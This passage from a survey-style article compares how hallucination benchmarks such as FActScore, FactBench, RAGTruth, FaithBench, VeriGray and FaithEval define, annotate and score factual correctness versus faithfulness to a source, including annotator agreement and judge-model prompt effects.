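hallucination score = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(all checkable claims)

The example gives (2 + 2)/5, or 0.8. The square root keeps the many correct claims in a long answer from obscuring its errors. The benchmark includes the prompts with the highest scores, so it favours questions that lead models to write unverifiable claims as well as false ones.

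How a benchmark treats undecidable claims can change how it ranks models. Llama 3.1 405B had a smaller share of unsupported claims than Llama 3.1 70B, but the largest share of undecidable ones. On the hardest prompts, the 405B model scored 68.6% and the 70B model scored 70.1%.

Some published error counts also combine false claims with other kinds without making this obvious. Wang and colleagues report factual errors in 61 of their 94 answers, but only 53 contain a claim that the annotators found false. The other eight apparently count as wrong because they contain claims that nobody could verify. FActScore also counts "irrelevant" claims against the system. If these were excluded, PerplexityAI's share of supported claims would rise from 71.5% to about 85%.

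For the human labels in FactBench, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues combined refuted claims and claims that were impossible to determine from the start, under the label "other". Three people searched the web and labelled 4,467 claims as "factual" or "other", with two people labelling each claim. They agreed on 85.9% of claims, with a kappa of 0.57. If both annotators used the labels at similar rates, these figures imply that when one chose "other", the second did so only about two-thirds of the time. Even when both chose "other", one may have found the claim false and the second merely unverifiable.

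### Opinions and vague wording

Whether an opinion counts as an error depends on the benchmark. In a biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman, PerplexityAI copied a journalist's prediction, quoted on Wikipedia, that his achievements would prove as heroic as the characters he played. FActScore counts this claim as unsupported, along with four other subjective claims among the 30 that Min and colleagues examined. Under the Factcheck-Bench guidelines, an annotator would set such a sentence aside as an opinion, so it would not affect the score.

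FactBench keeps many borderline cases. Its software treats the exact memory bandwidth of a graphics card as a verifiable fact. Checking a claim that the difference between two cards is "relatively small" also requires deciding what counts as small. The software usually labels such wording undecidable, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute much of Llama 3.1 405B's low score to adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". A model could therefore improve its score by using fewer such adjectives, even if it knew no more facts.

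Benchmark builders also remove whole questions. Wang and colleagues dropped 16 of the 110 answers they had begun to annotate, including seven that described procedures and six that answered non-factual questions. They concede that users need such answers checked too. *HalluScore*, a set of 827 Arabic questions, excludes questions that are ambiguous, ask for an opinion or have answers that differ between reliable sources. It also excludes law because the rules vary between countries.

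### Facts that change with time

The claim that Canada has no king was true until September 2022, when Elizabeth II died and Charles III succeeded her. The claim about 15 other realms became false in November 2021, when Barbados became a republic. An annotator searching the web in 2023 would find evidence against both claims.

FEVER avoids the problem of changing facts by tying its labels to a fixed copy of Wikipedia, although a detector that searches today's web may then have good reason to disagree with a label. HalluScore includes the date in some questions, such as one about Qatar's value-added tax rate in 2025. Wang and colleagues removed four questions, including one about who chaired a 2023 conference, because the model had no access to current data. FactBench gives undecidable claims only half weight when choosing prompts, partly because of outdated knowledge.

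FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change quickly, takes the strictest approach. As *OpenFactCheck* applies it, an answer is correct only if every claim in it is true and up to date. This fits what a user wants to know, but someone has to keep updating the reference answers.

### Wrong answers that don't count as hallucinations

HalluScore uses the rule described earlier, under which a wrong answer is a hallucination only if the model states it as fact. "I don't know" does not count as a hallucination. A wrong answer introduced with a phrase such as "many people believe" still does, presumably because the phrase attributes the claim to others without expressing doubt.

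A HalluScore rate is therefore not an error rate, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. But the prompt asked for a brief answer without details, which left little room to express doubt, so most of the wrong answers were probably stated as fact. Among the 17 models tested, factual hallucinations ranged from 25.2% of answers for GPT-5 to 85.0% for Noon, a small Arabic model.

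The rule also labels an answer "no hallucination" if the main answer is right but the model adds something false, and annotators record the false words separately. *Halluscoring 2026* combined this data with a second Arabic set, HalluTruthQA, in which one wrong date or citation makes the whole answer a hallucination. Detectors could therefore be trained on opposite labels for the same kind of answer. The effect on the HalluScore part is probably small, because these partly wrong answers make up at most about 4% of any model's output.

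HalluScore's two annotators reached a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model, compared with 0.57 in FactBench, probably mainly because they had much less to decide. They were given a verified answer and its supporting evidence, while FactBench's annotators had to search the web. The reference answers average 3.4 words and the models' answers between 5 and 25, so there was usually one fact to compare. HalluScore's builders had also removed ambiguous and disputed questions. HalluTruthQA's annotators, who worked with reference answers that experts had verified, also reached a high kappa, 0.92. If HalluScore's annotators had had to find evidence for claims in long answers, their agreement would probably have been much closer to FactBench's.

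## Checking a statement against a supplied source

An annotator checking faithfulness only has to consult the supplied source, but the work can still be slow. Chen and colleagues took the sources for TRIVIA+ from five existing question sets, and the longest source has 94,000 characters. An annotator has to find the passage that supports a sentence to label it as supported, and has to be sure that the source contains no such passage to label it as not mentioned.

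### One sentence in TRIVIA+

In the paper's worked example, a model answers a question about when the Battle of Gettysburg took place. The source gives the dates and place and describes the battle as having the most casualties of the war, but gives no number. The second sentence of the answer places the battle near Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and puts the casualties at over 50,000.

The annotator reads the question, the answer and the source, and highlights the fewest phrases in the source needed to judge each sentence of the answer. The annotator then gives each sentence one of four labels. "Supported" means that the source backs the sentence, "contradicted" means that the source conflicts with it, and "not mentioned" means that the source does neither. "Supplementary" is for remarks that don't bear on the question, such as a note that the answer reflects the model's understanding of the article.

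The source supports the location but not the number, and the sentence can have only one label. When several labels fit equally well, the guidelines rank "contradicted" first, then "not mentioned", then "supported", so this sentence is labeled "not mentioned". A web search would probably confirm the number, but under the guidelines annotators should not use the web for claims about specific events, dates or people.

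One person's label is not very reliable. Chen and colleagues gave 18 fluent English speakers two rounds of training, checked their work and sent them feedback on systematic mistakes. Individual annotators were then right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the second figure would have been about 92% or higher. Several annotators therefore probably made the same mistake on some sentences, and extra votes help less with those.

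Two annotators labelled each sentence in the first third of the data. If they disagreed, two more voted. If fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two voted.

Before the second round, Chen and colleagues removed several weak annotators using the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979 that estimates how reliable each annotator is without an answer key. It can start from the majority vote on each sentence and count how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and uses the new labels to update the reliability estimates, repeating both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it cannot detect a mistake that most of them share. For the other two thirds of the data, three of the remaining annotators voted on each sentence.

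Where three people voted independently, their agreement was only 0.46 by Fleiss' kappa, which Chen and colleagues attribute to difficult and ambiguous material. The majority vote decided each sentence's label. An answer counts as unfaithful if the source contradicts or does not mention any sentence in it, so the casualty figure makes the whole Gettysburg answer unfaithful.

Of the 224 unfaithful answers in the TRIVIA+ test set, 197 contradict their source, judging by the detection rates that Chen and colleagues publish for each type of error. The other 27 make claims that the source doesn't mention, without contradicting it. The word-overlap filter that Chen and colleagues used to choose questions may explain the high share of contradictions, because it favours wrong answers over right answers with unsupported additions.

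### Marked spans in RAGTruth

In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked spans in 17,790 model responses instead of labelling sentences. In the question-answering task, a model answers from three web passages. In the data-to-text task, it writes an overview of a restaurant or bar from a database record, with fields such as reservations and WiFi, and up to three customer reviews.

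Annotators also classified each span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, a model recommended an ultrasound scan in weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for the best pictures, while the passage gave weeks 24 to 30. In one case of subtle baseless information, a recipe said to stir in onions and the model wrote "cooked onions". Baseless spans clearly outnumber conflicts in RAGTruth, the reverse of the pattern in TRIVIA+.

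Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field labelled each response, with a third review if they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. The first figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83 if both annotators found errors in about 43% of responses, the overall rate in the corpus. That kappa is much higher than in TRIVIA+, perhaps partly because the sources are shorter. The lower agreement on spans suggests that noticing an error is easier than agreeing on exactly which words are wrong. Some users of the corpus don't need span labels. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, scores detectors only on whole answers.

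Annotators treat a blank field in a business record as unknown, so they mark an error if the WiFi field is blank and a model writes that the restaurant has no WiFi. This rule accounts for 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's overviews, but only 69 of the 384 in GPT-3.5's. Without it, GPT-4 would have less than half as many marked spans as GPT-3.5 (145 versus 315), rather than a similar number.

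### Judge models in FACTS Grounding

TRIVIA+ uses the four labels from FACTS Grounding, with small changes. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe FACTS Grounding in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. It has 1,719 human-written requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. Judge models label the responses. Jacovi and colleagues chose a prompt for each judge using a separate set of 402 human-labeled responses.

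A response of any length fails if even one claim lacks support in the prompt, except for claims that need no support, such as greetings and opinions. Three judges give separate verdicts, and the benchmark averages their scores. The Grounding scores given earlier come from the second version, for which Cheng and colleagues replaced the judges with improved ones.

### Ten datasets with two labels

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) combined ten human-labelled datasets into LLM-AggreFact, a test for detectors. Each item pairs a statement with a document, and the test portion has about 13,000 items.

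| Dataset | Statements | Checked against | Test items | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/Daily Mail | Model summaries | The news article | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact, XSum | Model summaries | The news article | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval, MediaSum | Sentences from model summaries | The interview | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval, MeetingBank | Sentences from model summaries | The council meeting | 772 | 19% |
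| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines | The pages cited | 1,088 | 27% |
| LFQA | Sentences from long model answers | Documents given to the model | 1,911 | 41% |
| ExpertQA | Sentences answering experts' questions | Documents cited or retrieved | 3,702 | 20% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | Wikipedia paragraphs | 1,710 | 77% |
| Factcheck-Bench | Atomic claims, mostly from ChatGPT | Web passages found afterwards | 1,566 | 76% |
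| WiCE | Claims in Wikipedia, written by people | The web pages cited | 358 | 69% |

In several of these sets, the model never saw the document, so the label describes how a statement relates to a text rather than how well the model followed its source. Factcheck-Bench annotators found only 24% of the claims false, but 76% of the benchmark's test items in LLM-AggreFact are unsupported. Most of the passages retrieved by web search were irrelevant to the claim, and a true claim paired with an irrelevant passage is labeled unsupported.

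The original datasets also used different labels. Five of them had a category for partial support, which Tang, Laban and Durrett changed to "unsupported". A sentence with three supported facts and one unsupported detail gets the same label as one that is entirely invented. This makes the pool simple to score and suits a reader who wants to rely on the whole sentence. But the pooled label no longer shows how much of the sentence is unsupported, or whether the document contradicts it.

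Tang, Laban and Durrett left out HaluEval because its errors are inserted. They also left out FActScore because its annotators could have used different Wikipedia articles from those a detector would retrieve. Many of its labels would then be wrong for the document the detector retrieved.

### How much outside knowledge is allowed

Checking a sentence against a source always requires some outside knowledge, if only of the language. Annotators therefore need to know how much outside knowledge they may use, and the limit differs between benchmarks.

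In TRIVIA+, annotators may recognise a paraphrase, do arithmetic or draw a conclusion from the source. If an article says a company will pick, pack and ship products, it supports the sentence that the company handles fulfilment logistics. Annotators may also use an article's timestamp to work out what "today" means. One answer dated a Bank of America share price to 8 August 2024, but the source was timestamped 1 August, so the right label is "contradicted". Annotators may look up general terms and concepts, but not facts about particular people or events. For example, one answer described Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer, but the source called him only "Docter", so the label under the guidelines is "not mentioned".

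RAGTruth is also strict in that annotators mark any added fact as an error, even if it may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues point out that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. Applications that supply documents also usually tell the model not to add facts of its own. But annotators also flag additions that may be true, so users can choose to accept them. The flag covers 13.5% of all marked spans and 29% of those in question answering.

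The judges in FACTS Grounding did not all have the same instructions. The prompt chosen for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o rules out world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", while the one chosen for Claude 3.5 Sonnet says to check each sentence against the evidence but has no rule about world knowledge. The final score therefore averages verdicts from judges that may differ in how much world knowledge they allow.

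### FaithBench's three kinds of unsupported text

Bao and colleagues gave FaithBench's annotators more labels to choose from. Eleven people, mostly specialists in detecting such errors, marked spans in the summaries, with two or three assigned to each batch. They labeled a span "unwanted" if it was a clear and unwelcome error, "benign" if it was an addition that the passage doesn't support but a reader would accept, and "questionable" if people may reasonably disagree about it.

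The annotators' instructions give examples of each label. If "President Biden" in the passage becomes "Joe Biden" in the summary, the added first name is benign. If a train's delay is given as 2 hours and 45 minutes in the passage and "almost 3 hours" in the summary, the change is questionable. Calling a pizza "yummy" in the summary is unwanted if the passage never describes the pizza.

Benign and unwanted additions are hard to tell apart in practice. Annotators gave the label "benign" to a summary that called *Finding Dory* a film when its passage gave only the director and screenwriters. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases in China and other countries as of 22 February 2020, and the summary described them as cases of a disease. The annotators labelled this "unwanted", although most readers would know what the cases were. Bao and colleagues define an unsupported addition as unwanted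 only if it isn't factual, so "benign" would have been the better label.

The agreement figures also show that these middle categories are difficult. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.748 for telling unwanted errors from fully supported text, 0.679 when benign additions counted as acceptable, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third category. Annotators could discuss their disagreements after a first round of working alone, in which agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

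### VeriGray's category for outside knowledge

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that FaithBench's categories "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective to apply consistently, and they dispute several of its labels. Annotators for their own benchmark, VeriGray, judge whether outside evidence would complete the source's support for a statement, rather than whether a reader would welcome the added information.

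One source article says that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that he earned a sixth jacket in 1986. A model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The article supports this only if the reader knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues label such a sentence "Out-Dependent", meaning that the document doesn't entail the sentence on its own but does when combined with outside knowledge. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

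Text that states nothing to check is labeled "No-Fact", and a sentence whose label would depend on how it is read is labeled "Ambiguous". Other sentences are labeled explicitly supported, implicitly supported, contradicting or fabricated.

To use the Out-Dependent label, an annotator must cite a reliable web page, which makes the decision easier to check than a judgment about what readers would accept. Knowledge of the language counts as part of the document, but annotators could still disagree about whether the meaning of "green jacket" is a fact about English or about golf. There may also be no web page that confirms a true sentence, and an annotator who finds no evidence would have to call it fabricated, the same problem fact-checkers face when a search finds nothing.

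Ding and colleagues reused FaithBench's passages and kept existing summaries, adding new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students annotated the resulting 2,044 sentences and reviewed each other's work.

| Group | Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Explicitly supported | 61% |
| Faithful | Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Not sure | Out-Dependent | 9% |
| Not sure | Ambiguous | Under 1% |
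| Unfaithful | Fabricated | 12% |
| Unfaithful | Contradicting | About 3% |

Sentences that need outside knowledge are more than half as common as clearly unfaithful ones. The exact proportion may not apply to ordinary summaries, because the passages come from a set that Bao and colleagues selected to be hard for detectors.

### What happens when the labels are reduced to two

Most scores need two labels, so each scheme has to assign the middle cases to one of them. The name "Joe" in the Biden example shows how much this choice matters. FaithBench's label comes from its instructions, and the others are the labels each scheme's rules would most likely give.

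| Scheme | Label for the added "Joe" | When reduced to two labels |
|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ | Not mentioned | Error |
| RAGTruth | Baseless, flagged as possibly true | Error, unless the user accepts flagged spans |
| FACTS Grounding | Depends on whether the judge finds the name trivial | Either |
| FaithBench | Benign | No error |
| VeriGray | Out-Dependent | Left out of the score |

A strict rule like that of TRIVIA+ is simple and suits applications where every detail must come from the source, but it counts a harmless added first name the same as an invented casualty figure.

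In FaithBench, the choice of which spans count as errors changes how models rank. If only unwanted errors count, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contain one, which puts it fourth of the ten models. If questionable and benign spans also count, the figure rises to 84% and it ties for seventh. Much of the increase comes from the 21% of Claude's summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition. When testing detectors, Bao and colleagues count questionable spans as errors and benign ones as acceptable, so a detector can lose points for disagreeing with a label that the annotators considered debatable.

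Ding and colleagues leave the middle cases out of their two-label scores. This avoids penalising a detector for a debatable verdict, but the scores then don't measure how it handles roughly a tenth of the sentences. The effect on error rates for the models that write the summaries can be larger. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were in the "not sure" group, so its error rate could be 6% or 22%, depending on whether "not sure" sentences count as errors.

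Ding and colleagues also offer a score that keeps the middle cases. It orders the labels from contradicting to explicitly supported, takes every pair of sentences with different labels, and checks whether the detector rates the more faithful sentence higher. A wrong order counts as one error and a tie as half an error, so a detector that gives every sentence the same verdict has a loss of 50%. However, the detectors' verdicts are still reduced to "faithful" and "unfaithful", which makes many ties unavoidable. With the label shares above, even a detector that perfectly separated the two faithful labels from the others would have a loss of about 17%. The best system they tested, GPT-5 with access to the saved web pages, had a loss of 31.9%, so about half of it comes from the two-label format.

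## Statements that are true but unsupported, or supported but false

The added first name "Joe" is hard to label because it is true but missing from the source. The reverse also happens when a model repeats a mistake in its source. The BBC article about Zac Goldsmith gives examples of three of the four combinations of truth and support. For the fourth, a false but supported statement, Bang and colleagues imagine a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars.

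| | The source supports it | The source doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Zac Goldsmith ran for mayor of London | The election was in 2016 |
| False | The 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars | The Conservative MP was called Zac Goldwin |

An annotator checking factual correctness rejects the bottom row, and one checking faithfulness rejects the right column. They therefore disagree about 2016 and Mars.

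In Bang and colleagues' example, a document gives Mars as the location of the 2024 Olympics. A user asks where the Olympics took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though Paris was the host. "Mars" would be correct here because the user asked what the document says, but it would be false in reply to a plain question about the Olympics. Benchmark builders therefore have to decide whether an answer is about the document or about the world before they can place it in the table.

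### A reference answer in place of a source

True but unsupported statements cause problems even in benchmarks meant to measure factual correctness. Researchers often test detectors on question sets that include a short reference answer for each question. A model answers the questions, and software labels each answer by comparing it with the reference. The software uses the reference much as a faithfulness annotator uses a supplied source, even though the model never saw the reference.

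Valjakka and colleagues call this "reference faithfulness" and use two formulas to contrast it with factual correctness. In the formulas, R is the set of reference answers, c is a claim in the model's answer, ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not". A label of 1 means an error.

faithfulness label = 1 if R ⊭ c for at least one claim c

correctness label = 1 if, for at least one claim c, either R ⊨ ¬c or c is specific and false

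A specific claim contains a checkable detail, such as a date, name or number. One question in the data asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The two labels agree on three kinds of answer and differ on a fourth.

| Answer | Kind of answer | Faithfulness label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Correct, nothing added | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
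| Melbourne, the capital of New South Wales | Correct, with a false detail | 1 | 1 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Correct, with a true detail | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a shortened version of a real model answer. The reference "Melbourne" does not entail that the city is a state capital, so the faithfulness label is 1, but the detail is true, so the correctness label is 0.

If the reference is correct, every statement it supports is true, so the two labels can differ only on statements that are true but unsupported. The faithfulness label therefore flags every false statement and some true ones as well. Researchers who use it to count factual errors will count too many.

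Under Valjakka and colleagues' correctness label, one false added detail, such as a wrong date, makes the whole answer an error, whereas *HalluScore* does not count a right answer with a false addition as an error. But Valjakka and colleagues accept "I am not sure" and vague or incomplete answers that don't contradict the reference, so an answer without an error label may still be useless.

### Nine hundred answers and seven judge models

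Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters on 300 questions, drawn about equally from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all the answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference and searching Wikipedia or the web for details it didn't settle. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (kappa = 0.808). The first annotator found errors in 401 of the 900 answers and none in the other 499.

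Seven judge models then labelled the same answers with two main prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination is any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and judges may not use outside knowledge. Under the correctness prompt, only contradictions and specific falsehoods count as errors, and a detail's absence from the reference isn't necessarily a contradiction. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels, first for the faithfulness prompt and then for the correctness prompt.

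| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
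| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

GPT-5.4's results changed the most between the two prompts. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had found correct, so its agreement with the human labels was close to chance. Of the 499 correct answers from all three models, it flagged 381 with the faithfulness prompt and 76 with the correctness prompt.

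The first prompt told GPT-5.4 to reject unsupported claims, but the human labels used to score it accepted unsupported claims that were true, so the result doesn't mean that it was a bad judge under that prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 84 of the correct answers with the same prompt, which suggests that it applied a looser rule than the prompt stated. Nobody labelled the answers by hand for reference faithfulness, so the study can't show which judge followed the prompt better, but it does show that two strong models can apply the same definition very differently.

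The correctness prompt also led judges to miss more errors. GPT-5.4 missed 4 of the 401 errors with the faithfulness prompt and 47 with the correctness prompt, and GPT-5-mini's misses rose from 15 to 66. A judge that rejects nearly every added detail will catch the false ones, but separating them from the true ones requires factual knowledge, and the prompt supplied no evidence beyond the reference. Llama-3-8B did worst, missing 117 of the 153 errors in Mistral's answers.

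### Is it the rule or the wording?

The two prompts use different definitions, but the correctness prompt is also longer and has the judge answer a series of yes-or-no questions, which might have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a step-by-step version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt, and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini.

| | Short prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
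|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Switching from the faithfulness definition to the correctness definition raised kappa by 0.305 with short prompts and by 0.434 with step-by-step prompts. Adding the steps made little difference under the correctness definition but lowered agreement under the faithfulness definition, presumably because the judge then applied the stricter rule more thoroughly. A third main prompt, with extra rules for awkward cases, was no better overall than the ordinary correctness prompt.

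In another experiment, Valjakka and colleagues tested whether the judges were objecting to added details. They took 140 answers that both annotators had found free of errors and had GPT-5.6 Sol reduce each to its core answer by deleting words, without changing any. People checked the results and threw out two faulty cuts. The other 138 answers shrank from an average of 48.4 words to 15.6.

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers, including the one about the Yarra, went from flagged to passed, and four went from passed to flagged. Added material therefore explains more than half of these false alarms. Some of this material made no factual claim about the world, such as an opening in which the model called itself "a helpful and honest AI". The remaining 32 false alarms must have other causes.

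### Labels from word overlap and entailment

Many published tests of detectors use simpler rules than a judge model. Several of the papers that Valjakka and colleagues review label an answer correct if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, exceeds 0.3 or 0.5. The reference answer about the Yarra is one word, and the model's full answer contains that word among 19. Precision is 1/19 and recall is 1, so the usual form of ROUGE-L, their harmonic mean, is 0.10. This is below both thresholds, so the correct answer would be labeled an error.

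These thresholds make more sense for answers of a few words. On their own data, Valjakka and colleagues had to lower the threshold to between 0.03 and 0.07 to get the best agreement with the human labels. With a threshold that low, a wrong answer can pass by sharing a word or two with the reference, and the rule missed 197 of the 401 errors.

They also used a model trained to recognise entailment to test whether the reference entailed each answer. This applies the faithfulness formula almost literally, and the model flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers. This may be partly because a reference can be a single word. "Melbourne" doesn't entail the sentence "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne", because the rest of the information is in the question.

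The exact figures are specific to this data, in which all the questions are in English, the references are short, and the answers come from small models. A length limit cut off 258 answers mid-text, and the annotators labelled them as they stood. Agreement also falls as answers get longer. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers up to 32 tokens long, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The gain from changing the definition is much larger than these uncertainties for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, and it appears in both complete and cut-off answers.

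### When the reference answer is wrong

The correctness formula still depends on the reference being right. If the stored answer to the Yarra question were "Sydney", a model that correctly answered "Melbourne" would contradict the reference and get an error label.

A model that answered "Sydney" should get an error label as well, since the formula also rejects specific falsehoods. But Valjakka and colleagues' annotators looked for outside evidence only when the reference left a claim unresolved. The reference would appear to settle this one, so "Sydney" would pass. A single mistake in the reference would cause both the true answer and the false answer to be mislabeled.

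Bang and colleagues report that TruthfulQA, which supplied a third of the questions in the study, contains incorrect reference answers. A reference can also go out of date, as "Tokyo" did for the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The formula separates truth from support when the reference omits a detail, but not when it gets the detail wrong.

### False sources written on purpose

When a supplied source is right, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the source, because it may already have known the answer. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) therefore created sources that contradict common knowledge. They took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. They used software to keep each source that contained all the words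 of the wrong answer. In a pilot study, this check had agreed almost perfectly with people's judgments. About 1,000 questions remained.

The model under test is told to reply with the exact answer, using only the information in the source. When the source is false, the model scores a point for giving the false answer that the source supports. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a source, but gave the answer supported by a false source only 47.5% of the time. People reached 95% on a sample, so the sources were clear enough to answer from.

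Ming and colleagues treat the difference as a failure of faithfulness. If the same replies were scored for factual correctness, GPT-4o could get at most 52.5%, since at least 47.5% of its answers were false. A model that ignored the sources and answered from memory would score far higher on correctness but get almost nothing on FaithEval. FaithEval also gives no credit for warning that the source is wrong unless the reply contains the false answer, and a reply that mentions the false answer only to reject it might count as faithful.

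*aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, uses FaithEval and also treats following the false source as the right response. That makes sense if the user wants to know what a document says, but a model that answers questions from web pages this way would pass on any mistakes in them.

FaithEval's other two tasks avoid this problem. In one, about 2,400 questions come with a source that lacks the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". For example, the question might be about commuters in Dallas in 2009 when the source gives figures for 2015. In the other, 1,500 questions come with documents that disagree, such as two that give different names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*, and the model should reply "conflict". These replies describe the sources accurately, so a model can be faithful without stating a falsehood. *Thomson* (2026), which evaluates models for legal work,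 uses these two tasks and leaves out the one with false sources.

Even these tasks were hard for models in 2024. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when given the original sources, but identified only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. The GPT-4 models detected conflicts 89% of the time on average. But the instruction to watch for conflicts lowered accuracy when Ming and colleagues added it to questions with ordinary sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o from 85% to 83%.

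*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng et al., 2023) proposes that a model should detect when its source conflicts with what it has learned and identify the conflicting passages. Such a model might reply that the document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars but that the host was Paris. This is probably the most helpful answer for most users, but it is an error under a strict faithfulness rule because the document doesn't support the part about Paris.

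FaithEval's sources also differ from most wrong sources in practice, which are more likely to be outdated or slightly inaccurate than to claim that wood is magnetic. Its scores may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles an ordinary mistake in a document. *CUB* (2025) provides indirect evidence for this. It tests seven methods for improving how language models use the text they receive, and many of them score better on simple artificial data than on natural examples.

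A benchmark can also test where an answer came from without using false sources. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs a source that contains the answer with a similar one that doesn't. A faithful model should answer when given the first source and decline when given the second. If it answers correctly both times, it may be relying on memory. A benchmark that used only the first source would record the answer as true and supported, and would not detect this possible reliance on memory.

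### True additions in summaries

Summarisation researchers noticed true but unsupported details well before the current question-answering benchmarks appeared. Maynez and colleagues defended such details, arguing that people use background knowledge when they summarise. A good sports report, for instance, reflects an understanding of the game. They considered an addition acceptable if it was true and improved the summary, but acknowledged that researchers had no consensus on this.

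Their own data gave little reason to tolerate unsupported statements from the models of the time. More than 90% of the extrinsic errors they found were false as well as unsupported. The annotators judged only about 11% of the best model's unfaithful summaries to be true. The journalists' additions were often true, but they were about as common as the models', so a faithfulness label alone would make journalists and models look equally unreliable.

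*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) turned the distinction into a task of labelling names in summaries. An annotator or a detector first decides whether the article supports the name as the summary uses it. If it doesn't, they then decide whether the name is correct according to world knowledge, which makes it either "true but unsupported" or "false and unsupported". Ji and colleagues wrote in their survey that few researchers had explicitly evaluated true but unsupported additions, although fact-checking methods could be used to do so. Such additions can now be included under the "benign" label in FaithBench and the "Out-Dependent" label in VeriGray.

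VeriGray's figures suggest that true statements now make up a larger share of unsupported text than before. Outside evidence backed roughly three in eight of the sentences that the document alone did not support, and probably closer to three quarters of such sentences from GPT-5.

These shares aren't directly comparable with those from 2020. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as true only if all three annotators judged the whole of it true, while VeriGray's annotators worked on single sentences from passages chosen to be difficult. But newer models have far more factual knowledge, so more of their additions are likely to be true. If so, a faithfulness error rate is now a less reliable guide to how many false statements a model makes.

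### Which label to use

A faithfulness label suits tasks in which the reader needs to know what a particular document says. For example, a model might summarise a patient's record and add the usual dose of a drug. Even if that dose is correct in general, the addition is harmful because a doctor will assume it came from the record and could take it for the dose this patient received. Faithfulness labels also suit summaries of contracts, witness statements and minutes of meetings.

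For questions that a model answers from memory, the correctness label is better because the reference answer is a marking aid and isn't expected to contain everything true about the subject. Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders explicitly instruct judge models to accept correct details missing from the reference answer, and compare the judge's labels with a small set of human labels. The human annotators also have to use the correctness rule. If they used the faithfulness rule, they could agree closely with the judge while both rejected true answers.

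A news summary for general readers falls between these cases. Readers may welcome the year of an election even if the article leaves it out, so a publisher could reasonably allow true additions and reject false ones. Annotators would then have to check the summary against both the article and outside sources, which takes longer.

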